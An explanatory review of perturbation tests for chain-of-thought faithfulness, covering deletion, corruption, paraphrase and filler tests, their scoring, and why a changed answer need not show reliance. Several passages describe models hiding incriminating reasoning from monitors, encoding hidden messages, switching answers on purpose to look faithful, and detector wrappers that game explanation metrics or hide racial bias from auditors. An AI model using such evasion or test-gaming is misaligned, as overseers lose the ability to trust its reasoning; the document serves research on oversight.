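# Whether training on perturbation tests makes language models rely on their stated reasoning or only react to damaged text

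## How deleting or corrupting reasoning steps became a test of faithfulness

Large language models tend to answer hard questions better when they write out intermediate steps first. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write such steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. They called the result a chain of thought, a term that now covers any reasoning a model writes before its answer.

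A model's chain of thought may not show how it reached its answer, because the model may settle on an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. Researchers check for this with perturbation tests, in which they alter the written reasoning, for instance by deleting a step or inserting an error, have the model answer again, and measure how much the answer changes. They first used these tests to evaluate finished models. Developers can also train a model to score well on them, but then it is unclear whether the model has learned to use its steps or only to change its answer when the text looks damaged.

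### Faithfulness, and who needs it

The usual definition of faithfulness predates chain-of-thought prompting. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguished it from plausibility, or how convincing the explanation is to people. They gave the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. The judge cannot discover this by reading carefully, because a reader can only judge plausibility. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, since every explanation simplifies and would fail a yes-or-no standard.

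A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, under which the model's internal activations must encode the content of a step and that encoding must help cause the output.

People who oversee AI systems care about faithfulness because they read chains of thought to catch misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, reports that models exploiting a flaw in their training have often written beforehand that they intend to, in phrases like "Let's hack". The paper also argues that the standard transformer design gives reason to expect the text to be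 useful. Information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through the words the model writes, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the chain, though the calculation for an easy question may not.

The practice is now routine, and it has become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company monitors the model's full working record internally, including its chains of thought, but that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a readable chain can still mislead. The steps may justify an answer the model had already chosen, the model may need the extra computation that writing allows while the words reveal little of it, or the choice of words may carry a hidden code. Davies and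 Bearman want developers to publish scores from a set of tests, including perturbation tests, that covers all three, but no leading developer yet reports a full set.

An overseer could still misjudge a faithful chain of reasoning. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a jury of AI judges graded a model's analyses of software vulnerabilities using reference answers. The jury got 42% of the grades exactly right, while always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. But if the chain has no bearing on the answer, even an overseer who reads it perfectly learns little about the answer from it.

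### Four tests on one chain

Deletion was already an established way to test explanations. In the erasure tests that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, researchers remove the input words that an explanation marks as important and expect the model's decision to change. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the model's own reasoning instead of its input. The team, nearly all at Anthropic, worked mainly with a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of reasoning, which averaged four sentences.

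An invented example shows how these tests work. A model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 4 trays with 6 rolls each and selling 9 rolls. The choices are 13, 15, 19 and 33. The model writes: "Four trays of 6 make 24 rolls. The baker sells 9 of them. That leaves 24 − 9 = 15." It then picks 15.

In the **truncation test**, also known as early answering, the experimenter cuts the chain short and asks for the answer. Lanham and colleagues did this at every sentence break, starting from an empty chain. If the model answers 15 with no reasoning and still answers 15 as each sentence is added, the chain made no difference, and the reasoning looks post hoc, meaning it was written after the conclusion was settled. If the model answers 15 only once it has the later sentences, that counts as evidence of faithfulness. The chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on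 AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, which cover school-level science.

The **corruption test** replaces a reasoning step with a wrong or irrelevant one. In one version, called Adding Mistake, a second model rewrites one sentence to contain an error, the experimenter deletes everything after it, and the original model writes the rest. For example, "Four trays of 6 make 24 rolls" might become "Four trays of 6 make 28 rolls". A model that follows its written reasoning will then calculate 28 − 9 = 19 and pick 19. The answer counts as faithful if it changes, and an unchanged answer counts as a sign that the model ignored the chain.

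That scoring misses differences in how models respond to the change. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three continuations after a changed number: the model carries the error forward, ignores it, or notices and corrects it. Only carrying it forward changes the answer. A model that writes "wait, 4 × 6 is 24" has evidently read the altered sentence, but it gets the same score as one that ignored it. A changed answer can also be hard to interpret. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, the original chain calculates 24% of 30% and picks 7.2%. With 24% altered to 20%, the new chain arrives at 6%, which is not among the options, and picks 4.67%. They present this as the model taking the nearest option, although 7.2% is slightly nearer. The test records a changed answer whether or not the model chose the nearest option.

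In the **paraphrase test**, by contrast, the answer should stay the same. Another model rewords the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, so that it can't add its own solution, and the original model continues from there. For example, the reworded step "With 6 rolls on each of 4 trays, there are 24" should still lead to 15. If the answer changes, the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss. Lanham and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy with and without rewording, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps because its wording contains a hidden code.

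The test depends on how well the paraphrases preserve the meaning of the reasoning. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the same four kinds of edit on smaller open models and found that their paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as their planted mistakes did. They concluded that the paraphrases had altered the content, so they scored them as corruptions and counted a changed answer as faithful.

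The **filler-token test** replaces the whole chain of reasoning with rows of dots. Lanham and colleagues used it to check whether reasoning helps only because extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. If dots alone made the baker question easier, the model would be doing useful work that no reader could see. They found no gain in accuracy, which is compatible with faithfulness. On two tasks, accuracy fell slightly with long rows of dots, and they suggested this might be because the training data contained nothing like them.

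Later researchers score this test differently. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the chain with a single "..." and counts it as faithful if the answer changes, so a model that still picks 15 fails. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow the same convention in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, where the answer should change under truncation, mistakes and filler but stay the same under paraphrase.

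Lanham and colleagues meant each of the four tests to rule out one way of being unfaithful, not to prove faithfulness. They acknowledged that they had no independent way to observe the model's real process and check the results against it. In another well-known finding, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight tasks. They suspected that the larger model could often answer confidently without the chain. Those models are long obsolete and the percentages are of historical interest only, but the tests are still in use.

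### Two ways to keep score

The simplest score is the share of answers that change. If an experimenter plants a mistake in 200 chains and the model's final answer differs in 50 of them, the score is 25%. Lanham and colleagues instead recorded the share of answers that stayed the same at each point where they cut or corrupted the chain, then summarized each task's curve by the area above it. A larger area means the answers depended more on the intact chain. For truncation, the area ranged from 0.02 on the easier ARC set to 0.44 on AQuA, and for added mistakes, from 0.07 to 0.52 on the same two tasks. The area did not track how much the chain improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by about one percentage point, yet the task had the second-largest area on both tests.

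Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. A model can become much less sure of 15 and still pick it. The other common score therefore uses the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Write $a$ for that answer, $x$ for the question, $c$ for the original chain and $c'$ for the altered one. The drop in log-probability, as Resck and colleagues define it, is

$$\Delta \log p = \log P(a \mid x, c) - \log P(a \mid x, c').$$

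If the model gives the answer 15 a probability of 0.90 with its own chain and 0.60 after the edit, the log probability drops by ln(0.90/0.60), or about 0.41. The share of changed answers stays the same because 15 is still the top choice. If the probability falls to 0.09 instead, the drop is about 2.30.

The logarithm makes this a relative measure. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 and a fall from 0.30 to 0.10 are both 0.20 in plain probability, but the log drops are 0.25 and 1.10. Resck and colleagues preferred the log version because the plain difference can never exceed the starting probability, so it understates the effect when the model starts out unsure. In their data, the two measures rank individual chains almost identically.

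### Question decomposition and the first large gains

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried to raise scores like these by changing only the prompting. They did this work at the same time as the Lanham paper, which involved many of the same people. The model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, answered 1,200 questions from four tasks in each of three formats.

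One format was ordinary chain of thought. In another, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model broke the question into subquestions and answered them one after another in a single text. For example, to determine whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, it would generate a subquestion about when each band formed, answer 1996 and 2004, and conclude yes. Factored decomposition used similar subquestions, but the model answered each one in a fresh context, without the original question, and then received the collected answers to make a final decision. This was meant to make the model less likely to skew its intermediate answers toward the conclusion it was already inclined to give.

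To test truncation, they cut each reasoning sample after every step and again calculated an area score, but on a different scale from Lanham's. To test corruption, they had the model add a mistake at each of three randomly chosen steps, regenerated the rest of the reasoning, and counted how many answers changed.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
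| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation (area score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

Compared with ordinary chain of thought, decomposing the question within a single text tripled the share of answers that changed under corruption and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Weak corruptions are unlikely to explain the low figure for ordinary chain of thought, since Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have led to a different answer. Factored decomposition made answers even more sensitive to both deletion and corruption, but lowered accuracy by about four points.

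The measures did not all agree, though. Ordinary chain of thought and decomposition in a single text scored nearly the same on truncation, and ordinary chain of thought did better on a different kind of test. When the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, accuracy fell by an average of 11.3 points with ordinary chain of thought, 16.0 with single-text decomposition, and 3.6 with the factored version. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged the measures on a common scale and ranked both kinds of decomposition above ordinary chain of thought. Still, a change of prompt was enough to shift a faithfulness score substantially. They named training as a promising next step, and others have since trained models directly on perturbation scores.

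### From sensitivity to reliance

All these scores measure **sensitivity**, which is a change in the answer or its probability, for whatever reason, when someone alters the reasoning text. An overseer hopes to find **reliance**, which means that the model works out the answer from what the steps say, so altering their content changes the answer in the way the new content implies. Reliance is only part of faithfulness, because the stated reasoning can determine the answer and still leave out something else that influenced it, as Resck and colleagues point out.

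The tests infer reliance from sensitivity. Radhakrishnan and colleagues explicitly conclude that a model was not ignoring its reasoning if it changes its answer after they alter that reasoning, and they treat more frequent changes as stronger reliance. Resck and colleagues treat the size of the probability drop as the amount of reliance. Both interpretations assume that the altered step's content, rather than some other feature of the edited text, affected the answer, but neither score checks this. For example, when "24 rolls" becomes "28 rolls", a model that relies on the step should change its answer from 15 to 19, but a change to 13 or 33 adds just as much to the share of changed answers.

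## Why a changed answer need not mean that the step was used

A model can get from an altered step to a new answer by several routes, and only one of them is reliance.

### Routes from an altered step to a new answer

The model may recompute its answer from the edited step, which means it relies on that step. In the baker's problem, it would then answer 19 if the step were changed to "28 rolls" and 13 if it were changed to "22 rolls".

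The model may instead lose confidence because the text is odd. Language models learn from text in which one step usually leads to the next. A chain with a missing sentence or an uncorrected error is off-distribution, meaning unlike what the model normally reads or writes at that point. The model's probabilities can shift there for reasons unrelated to rolls. If the model had given 15 a probability of 0.40 and 33 a probability of 0.35, a slight disturbance could make 33 the more likely answer.

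Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, point out that a truncated chain may end in an incomplete or nonsensical sentence, so a drop in the answer's probability may partly reflect the strange input. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) warns of the risks of basing findings about faithfulness on such text. Some experimenters filter their edits. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, keeps an altered arithmetic step only if its length changes by at most two tokens and its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model, is at most 1.5 times the original. Filtering cannot fully solve the problem, because an error such as "four trays of 6 make 28 rolls" is itself unexpected to a model that can multiply.

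A model could also learn to switch to a different answer whenever the reasoning looks damaged. This requires detecting damage, but not understanding what the damaged step says. A model with no training on perturbation tests has no obvious reason to learn this rule, but a model rewarded whenever an edit changes its answer does. A model that recognized the test might even switch on purpose to look faithful. None of the experiments described below looked for such a rule, so it is still only a hypothesis about what training could produce.

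The answer may also change for reasons unrelated to the edit. A model that picks at random among four options will give a different answer on a second try three times out of four, even if nobody edits its chain of thought. A model that always picks the same letter will keep its answer whatever the edit.

### Two models with the same score

A toy model makes the ambiguity exact. It is invented, and its numbers are plain arithmetic, not measurements. A language model answers four-option questions, and for each question an experimenter alters a step so that the chain implies a different option. On a share $r$ of the questions, the model reads the steps and follows them, so its answer always changes. On the rest it answers from the question alone, but with probability $d$ it notices that the text is damaged and switches to one of the other three options at random. The share of changed answers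 is then

$$c = r + (1 - r)\,d.$$

Very different models can get the same score:

| Share of questions on which the model follows its steps ($r$) | Chance of switching on the rest ($d$) | Share of changed answers ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

With 200 questions, each of these models changes 160 answers. The model with $r = 0.8$ works out all 160 from its steps, while the model with $r = 0$ works out none from its steps. In this setup, a score of 0.80 shows only that reliance is between 0 and 0.80.

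A drop in the original answer's probability does not show whether a model follows its steps or only reacts to damaged text. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of the original answer, 15, from 0.90 to 0.09 in both kinds of model. The model that follows its steps moves the lost 0.81 to 19, the answer the edited step implies. The model that reacts to damage spreads it evenly over 13, 19 and 33, at 0.27 each. The log-probability of 15 falls by about 2.30 in both. Because the models differ in where the probability goes, some researchers use edits that imply one particular new answer.

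The ambiguity also matters for training, because equal increases in $r$ and $d$ can improve the score by nearly the same amount. Under the formula, a model with $r = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$ scores 0.28. If training raises $r$ by 0.1, the score rises to 0.37, and if it raises $d$ by 0.1 instead, the score rises to 0.36.

Even the upper limit on reliance depends on the assumption that a model always follows the steps it reads. Suppose a model reads its steps on 80% of the questions but repairs the planted error on half of those. If it never reacts to damage ($d = 0$), it scores 0.40, half the score of a model that never follows a step but reacts to damage 80% of the time.

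### Letter preferences and accuracy

Researchers have checked what these scores reflect in real models not trained on the tests. They found that fixed preferences for particular answer letters are among the things that distort the scores.

Lanham and colleagues had used a shortcut to compare models of different sizes. Instead of cutting and corrupting every chain, they counted how often a model gave the same answer with a chain of thought as without one, because this count predicted the results of the fuller tests well. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They also ran a version in which the options appeared in a different order with the chain than without it. Three of their models show the problem clearly on ARC-Easy,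 the easier of the two ARC sets:

| Model | Accuracy without a chain (%) | Accuracy with a chain (%) | Same answer, options in the same order (%) | Same answer, options in different orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 25.6 | 25.6 | 99.4 | 25.0 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 27.6 | 23.4 | 33.6 | 23.0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 93.1 | 90.9 | 91.1 | 89.2 |

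The smallest model was choosing a letter, whatever the letter stood for. With the options in the same order, it almost never changes its answer, so it looks almost completely unfaithful. With different orders, it gives the same answer only 25% of the time, and it is no more accurate than guessing. Bentham and colleagues used a version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, that always lists the correct answer as option A. The same model's accuracy without a chain fell from 100% to 26% when they shuffled the options.

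Llama 2 also kept its answer about 90% of the time, but mostly because it was usually right. It answered 93.1% of questions correctly without a chain and 90.9% with one. Each question has one correct option, so its two answers had to match on at least 84% of the questions. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model changed its answer on two-thirds of the questions, which makes it look like the most faithful of the three, although its accuracy is close to chance.

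To correct for models' preferences for certain answer letters, Bentham and colleagues divided the rate of identical answers by the rate at which the model chose the same letter twice without a chain. They measured this second rate by asking each question twice and shuffling the options in between. Before the correction, the measure had almost no linear relationship with accuracy across models and tasks ($R^2 = 0.025$, where 1 would be a perfect fit). After it, the relationship was strong ($R^2 = 0.740$), and more accurate models looked less faithful.

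Some of that relationship comes from the correction. A model that can answer the question correctly will pick the same option when its letter changes, which makes the divisor smaller and the corrected score larger. But the relationship was even stronger ($R^2 = 0.862$) in the version with different option orders, which involves no division.

The replication also weakens the earlier finding that faithfulness peaks at 13 billion parameters. The turning point came at about 1 billion in the Pythia family and apparently below 7 billion in Llama 2. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model is necessarily less faithful, and they caution against using the rate of changed answers as a measure of faithfulness. They suggest that capable models may already hold in their weights the information that a chain of thought would contain, and can use it without writing it out.

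Their test removes the whole chain, so the result applies most directly to truncation. An inserted error is more likely than truncation to sway a model that can answer correctly without the chain, because the text now supports a different answer. Such a model is still better able than others to ignore or correct the error, so accuracy probably affects corruption scores too.

### Step removal and human labels

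Accuracy is only an indirect check. A more direct check would test perturbation scores on chains already known to be faithful or unfaithful, but nobody can observe a model's reasoning well enough to sort chains that way. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used expert judgment instead in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*. Two specialists in language-model reasoning labeled more than 1,000 chains that four models wrote for questions in logic, math, biology and general knowledge.

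The specialists had to rely on signs in the text. They marked a chain as unfaithful if it seemed to justify a predetermined answer, or if its steps had no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step. They first worked separately, then discussed disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Their final agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 81.0 and 97.2, where 100 is perfect, but this procedure would produce high agreement in any case.

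Shen and colleagues then tested eleven detection methods against the labels. They reported F1 scores, which are high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful chains without flagging many faithful ones. On algebra problems, the Adding Mistake test scored 66.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 59.2 for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 37.4 and 40.7 for a random classifier. Removing steps scored 46.2 and 22.7. They concluded that such tests work when they edit a step the answer depends on, which is more likely in math. In questions about facts, the tests often edit a side remark, and the answer stays the same.

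Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, audited the released data and found a more serious problem with removing steps. They examined a score based on probabilities. For a question $x$ and a chain $c$ of $T$ steps that leads to the answer $a$, write $c_{-i}$ for the chain without step $i$. The score is

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a \mid x, c) - P(a \mid x, c_{-i})\right|.$$

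If the model gives the answer 15 a probability of 0.90 with the full three-step chain, and 0.80, 0.85 and 0.60 after the experimenter removes each step in turn, the differences are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.30, and the score is 0.15. A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful chain. Because the formula uses absolute differences, a deletion that makes the model more confident in its answer also raises the score.

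Angdembay and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the score matched the human labels. AUROC here is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen faithful chain above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Random scoring would give 0.5. On 633 chains from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.349 (95% confidence interval 0.305 to 0.389), which means the score usually ranked the unfaithful chain higher.

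| | Average score, faithful chains | Average score, unfaithful chains | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.230 | 0.405 | 0.333 |
| Wrong answers | 0.371 | 0.397 | 0.470 |

The reversal comes mainly from correct answers. Among wrong answers, the result is not distinguishable from chance.

Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can often solve it again. If the experimenter deletes "Four trays of 6 make 24 rolls", the model can multiply 4 by 6 again, so its answer hardly changes and the chain gets a low score. A model that wrote its chain to justify an answer it got some other way may be unable to work out the missing step, so its answer changes more and the chain gets a high score. On this view, the score measures how much the answer depends on the exact text.

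If that is right, deletion tests whether a step was necessary, not whether the model used it. A model can work out its answer from the 24 it wrote down and still be able to reach that answer without it. This would also help explain why the more accurate models in the experiments by Bentham and colleagues looked less faithful.

Angdembay and colleagues looked for the same pattern without human labels. They took math problems that a model had answered wrongly and posed them again with a hint from the user suggesting the correct answer. They kept the chains in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with chains from problems the model had solved unaided. On the multiple-choice problems, the AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen, so the score again tended to favor the chains from the hinted problems.

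This support is weaker than it seems, as they acknowledge. The comparison chains came from problems that the model could solve on its own, so we would expect low sensitivity to deletion there. When they asked the hinted problems again without a hint, the model solved 59% of them, so many of the supposed rationalizations were for problems it could solve without the hint.

The labels also have problems. They all come from one benchmark, and only 74 of the unfaithful chains with scores have correct answers. The reversal nearly disappears on the biology questions. The specialists could probably see whether an answer was correct, which may have influenced them. In the released data, 69% of the unfaithful chains have wrong answers, but the counts Shen and colleagues published (204 with wrong answers and 185 with correct ones) give 52%.

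The specialists judged faithfulness by reading, and, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, a reader can only judge plausibility. The audit therefore shows that removing steps and reading carefully give conflicting results, but not which result better reflects what the model did. Either way, a developer who trained a model to raise its step-removal score could not assume that expert readers would find its reasoning more faithful.

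### Testing the tests with edited facts

Zaman and Srivastava avoid the need for human readers by editing facts in a model, so that they know in advance which explanation should match its reasoning. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make two versions of the model, one in which Rihanna is a researcher and one in which she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation that Rihanna is a researcher should be faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

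They then run a faithfulness test on the researcher version, once with each explanation. A good test should give the researcher explanation the higher score. A test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, which would be 0.5 for random scores. The pairs cover fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning.

The published paper concludes that results vary by task and model, and that the filler-token test does best overall. Angdembay and colleagues cite a more negative conclusion from an earlier version, that all the tests often failed to beat a random baseline. In that version, scores on fact-checking differed widely between models. The filler-token test scored 0.824 with Qwen2.5 7B but 0.280 with Gemma 2 9B, truncation scored 0.752 and 0.416, and the Adding Mistake test scored 0.493 and 0.405. A score of 0.280 is far below chance, so with Gemma the filler-token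 test usually scored the unfaithful explanation as more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that off-distribution text may be responsible for such gaps between models. No test significantly beat chance on the questions that take several steps.

In the same version, scores based on probabilities did much better than scores that only record whether the answer changed, with 0.824 against 0.008 for the filler-token test with Qwen on fact-checking. Much of that gap must come from ties. If replacing either explanation leaves the answer unchanged, both explanations get the same yes-or-no score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The 0.008 therefore means that the two explanations almost always got the same yes-or-no score, not that the wrong one scored higher.

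The method works only if the edits change the model as intended. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured how often the edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, so it is doubtful which of the analogy explanations was faithful.

For the filler-token test at least, high diagnosticity also does not show that the drop in the answer's probability reflects reliance on the explanation rather than a reaction to a row of dots. The test replaces both explanations with the same dots. If the score is the drop in probability, the probability after the replacement is identical for both and cancels out of the comparison. The ranking then depends only on which *intact* explanation makes the model more confident in its answer.

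*CASE* (2026), which proposes a way to make chains of thought more faithful, cites Zaman and Srivastava's study as showing that the filler-token test and truncation are among the most reliable tests, and adopts both as its main perturbation measures. But Zaman and Srivastava compared the tests on models that had not been trained to do well on them. A test that ranks explanations correctly for such models can still give misleading results for a model whose training has changed how it reacts to damaged text.

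### Corruption tests in a wider toolkit

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless defend corruption tests against researchers who judge faithfulness only by whether a chain mentions a hint that changed the model's answer. Such researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer and its chain does not mention the hint, the chain counts as unfaithful. By this measure, at least 80% of the chains from three small open models were unfaithful. But when Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler-token test to the same chains, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. They concluded that a chain can leave out the hint and still contribute to the answer.

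Zaman and Srivastava also used a test that changes a model's weights to make it forget individual reasoning steps, then checks whether the answer it gives without a chain of thought changes. The results often differed from those of the filler-token test. Gemma 3 4B did relatively well on the filler-token test and poorly on the forgetting test, while Llama 3.2 3B showed the opposite pattern. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that no single measure captures faithfulness. They recommend that researchers report corruption tests and causal mediation analysis alongside hint-based evaluations.

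Causal mediation analysis separates the influence that a hint has through the chain from the influence it has directly. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the chain that the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the chain that the model writes after seeing the hint. Write $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the two effects are

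$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and chain. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving out the hint but supplying the chain that the model wrote with the hint present raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. In this example, the hint affects the answer more through the written reasoning than directly.

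With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every task, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, but usually smaller when the hint consisted of black squares next to the suggested options. With the metadata hint, the chains of a larger reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, made the hinted answer *less* likely.

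These results are better evidence of reliance than a count of changed answers. The model wrote the inserted chain itself, and no steps are missing or corrupted, so the chain is less likely to look damaged. The measure also tracks movement toward one particular answer, which a model that switched at random would not consistently favor. However, a chain written under the influence of a hint may state the hinted answer outright, and a model that copied that answer while ignoring the earlier steps would also show an indirect effect.

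## Recognising edited text and responding to it

To raise its perturbation score without using its reasoning, a model must be able to tell edited text from ordinary text and must tend to change its answer when it detects an edit. Researchers have built text classifiers that work this way. There is less evidence for language models. Several teams have tested whether language models can detect edits, mostly by asking them, but none of those teams trained a model to change its answers when it detected one.

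### A classifier that recognizes the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, worked with classifiers that put a label on a text, for example by deciding whether a movie review is positive or negative. An explanation of such a decision is usually a set of highlighted words that supposedly mattered most. Two scores from a benchmark called ERASER rate these explanations by removing words and checking the classifier's confidence. Write $x$ for the text, $\hat{y}$ for the label the classifier predicts, $\hat{e}$ for the highlighted words, $x \setminus \hat{e}$ for the words that remain without them, and $f$ for the classifier's probability. Then

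$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y} \mid x) - f(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus \hat{e}),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(\hat{y} \mid \hat{e}) - f(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier loses confidence when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is high if it stays confident when it is given only those words. Comprehensiveness closely resembles the deletion tests for chains of thought, which remove reasoning steps instead of highlighted words.

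Hsia and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." A classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for the full review and 0.4 without the highlighted words, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the classifier could detect the removal, it could lower the second probability to 0 and score 0.7, the highest score possible for that review.

To build such a classifier, they first trained another model, the case detector. To each training text they added two edited versions, one with only the highlighted words and one with only the rest. The detector learned to identify whether an input was the full text or one of the edited versions and, for an edited version, to predict which label the classifier had given the full text. This makes five cases with two labels, and $2|\mathcal{Y}| + 1$ cases with $|\mathcal{Y}|$ labels.

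They then put a wrapper around the original classifier. If the detector classifies a text as ordinary, the wrapper returns the original classifier's prediction. If the detector identifies a text as only the highlighted words from a "positive" review, the wrapper outputs "positive" with a probability of 1. If it identifies a text as a "positive" review with those words removed, the wrapper assigns a probability of 0 to "positive" and 1 to another label.

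They tried this with three established ways of choosing the highlighted words (attention, integrated gradients and LIME) and with words chosen at random. These are the results on Movies, a set of film reviews:

| How the words were chosen | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, with wrapper | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
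| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The wrapper did not change the classifier's F1 score on ordinary reviews, which stayed at 92.4, or the explanations of those reviews. Yet random highlighting scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness with the wrapper, well above the best real method's score of 0.38 without it.

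Sufficiency barely changed, mainly because it had little room to increase. If the classifier's confidence on the full text is $c$, sufficiency cannot exceed $1 - c$ and comprehensiveness cannot exceed $c$. A confident classifier can therefore score much higher on comprehensiveness, which rewards losing confidence after a deletion. The same is true of a language model that gives its answer a probability close to 1 when it has its full chain of thought.

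The wrapper also shows that the higher comprehensiveness score is misleading. To lower confidence in "positive", the detector must infer from the remaining words that the full review was labeled "positive". On Movies, it identified the right case for between 85.0% and 93.7% of inputs, so the remaining words were usually still enough to determine the label. High comprehensiveness should mean the opposite, that the classifier needed the highlighted words.

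The disguise was imperfect on some datasets. In the worst case, the wrapper lowered F1 from 71.4 to 70.3 on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and from 90.7 to 89.2 on FEVER, a fact-checking set, presumably because the detector mistook a few ordinary texts for edited ones.

### An earlier version that hid racial bias

Hsia and colleagues built on an attack with the opposite purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) wanted to show that a company could hide a discriminatory classifier from a regulator. LIME and SHAP are popular methods for explaining a single decision. They estimate how much each feature contributed by making many altered copies of the input and recording how the classifier's output changes. The altered copies often look nothing like real data. When plotted together, real criminal records and LIME's altered copies formed two visibly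 different clouds of points.

The attack combines a biased classifier, $f$, with a harmless one, $\psi$. A detector, $D$, gives 1 for an input that looks real and 0 for one that looks altered. The deployed classifier is

$$e(x) = D(x)\,f(x) + [1 - D(x)]\,\psi(x),$$

so real inputs get the biased decision and altered copies get the harmless one.

In one experiment, $f$ labeled defendants as high-risk based only on race, and $\psi$ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. A random forest, a standard type of classifier, selected which of the two to use for each input. LIME then ranked the made-up feature as most important for every defendant in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84% of them.

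Slack and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the detector. When the detector was poor, LIME and SHAP both still showed race as the main factor. LIME failed badly once the detector's F1 score passed about 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but only gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid the bias from it completely. A partly reliable detector was therefore enough to distort SHAP's explanations.

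The detectors were also specialized. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, while classifiers built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. A language model that learned to react to one kind of edit might likewise react only to that kind.

### Goodhart's law

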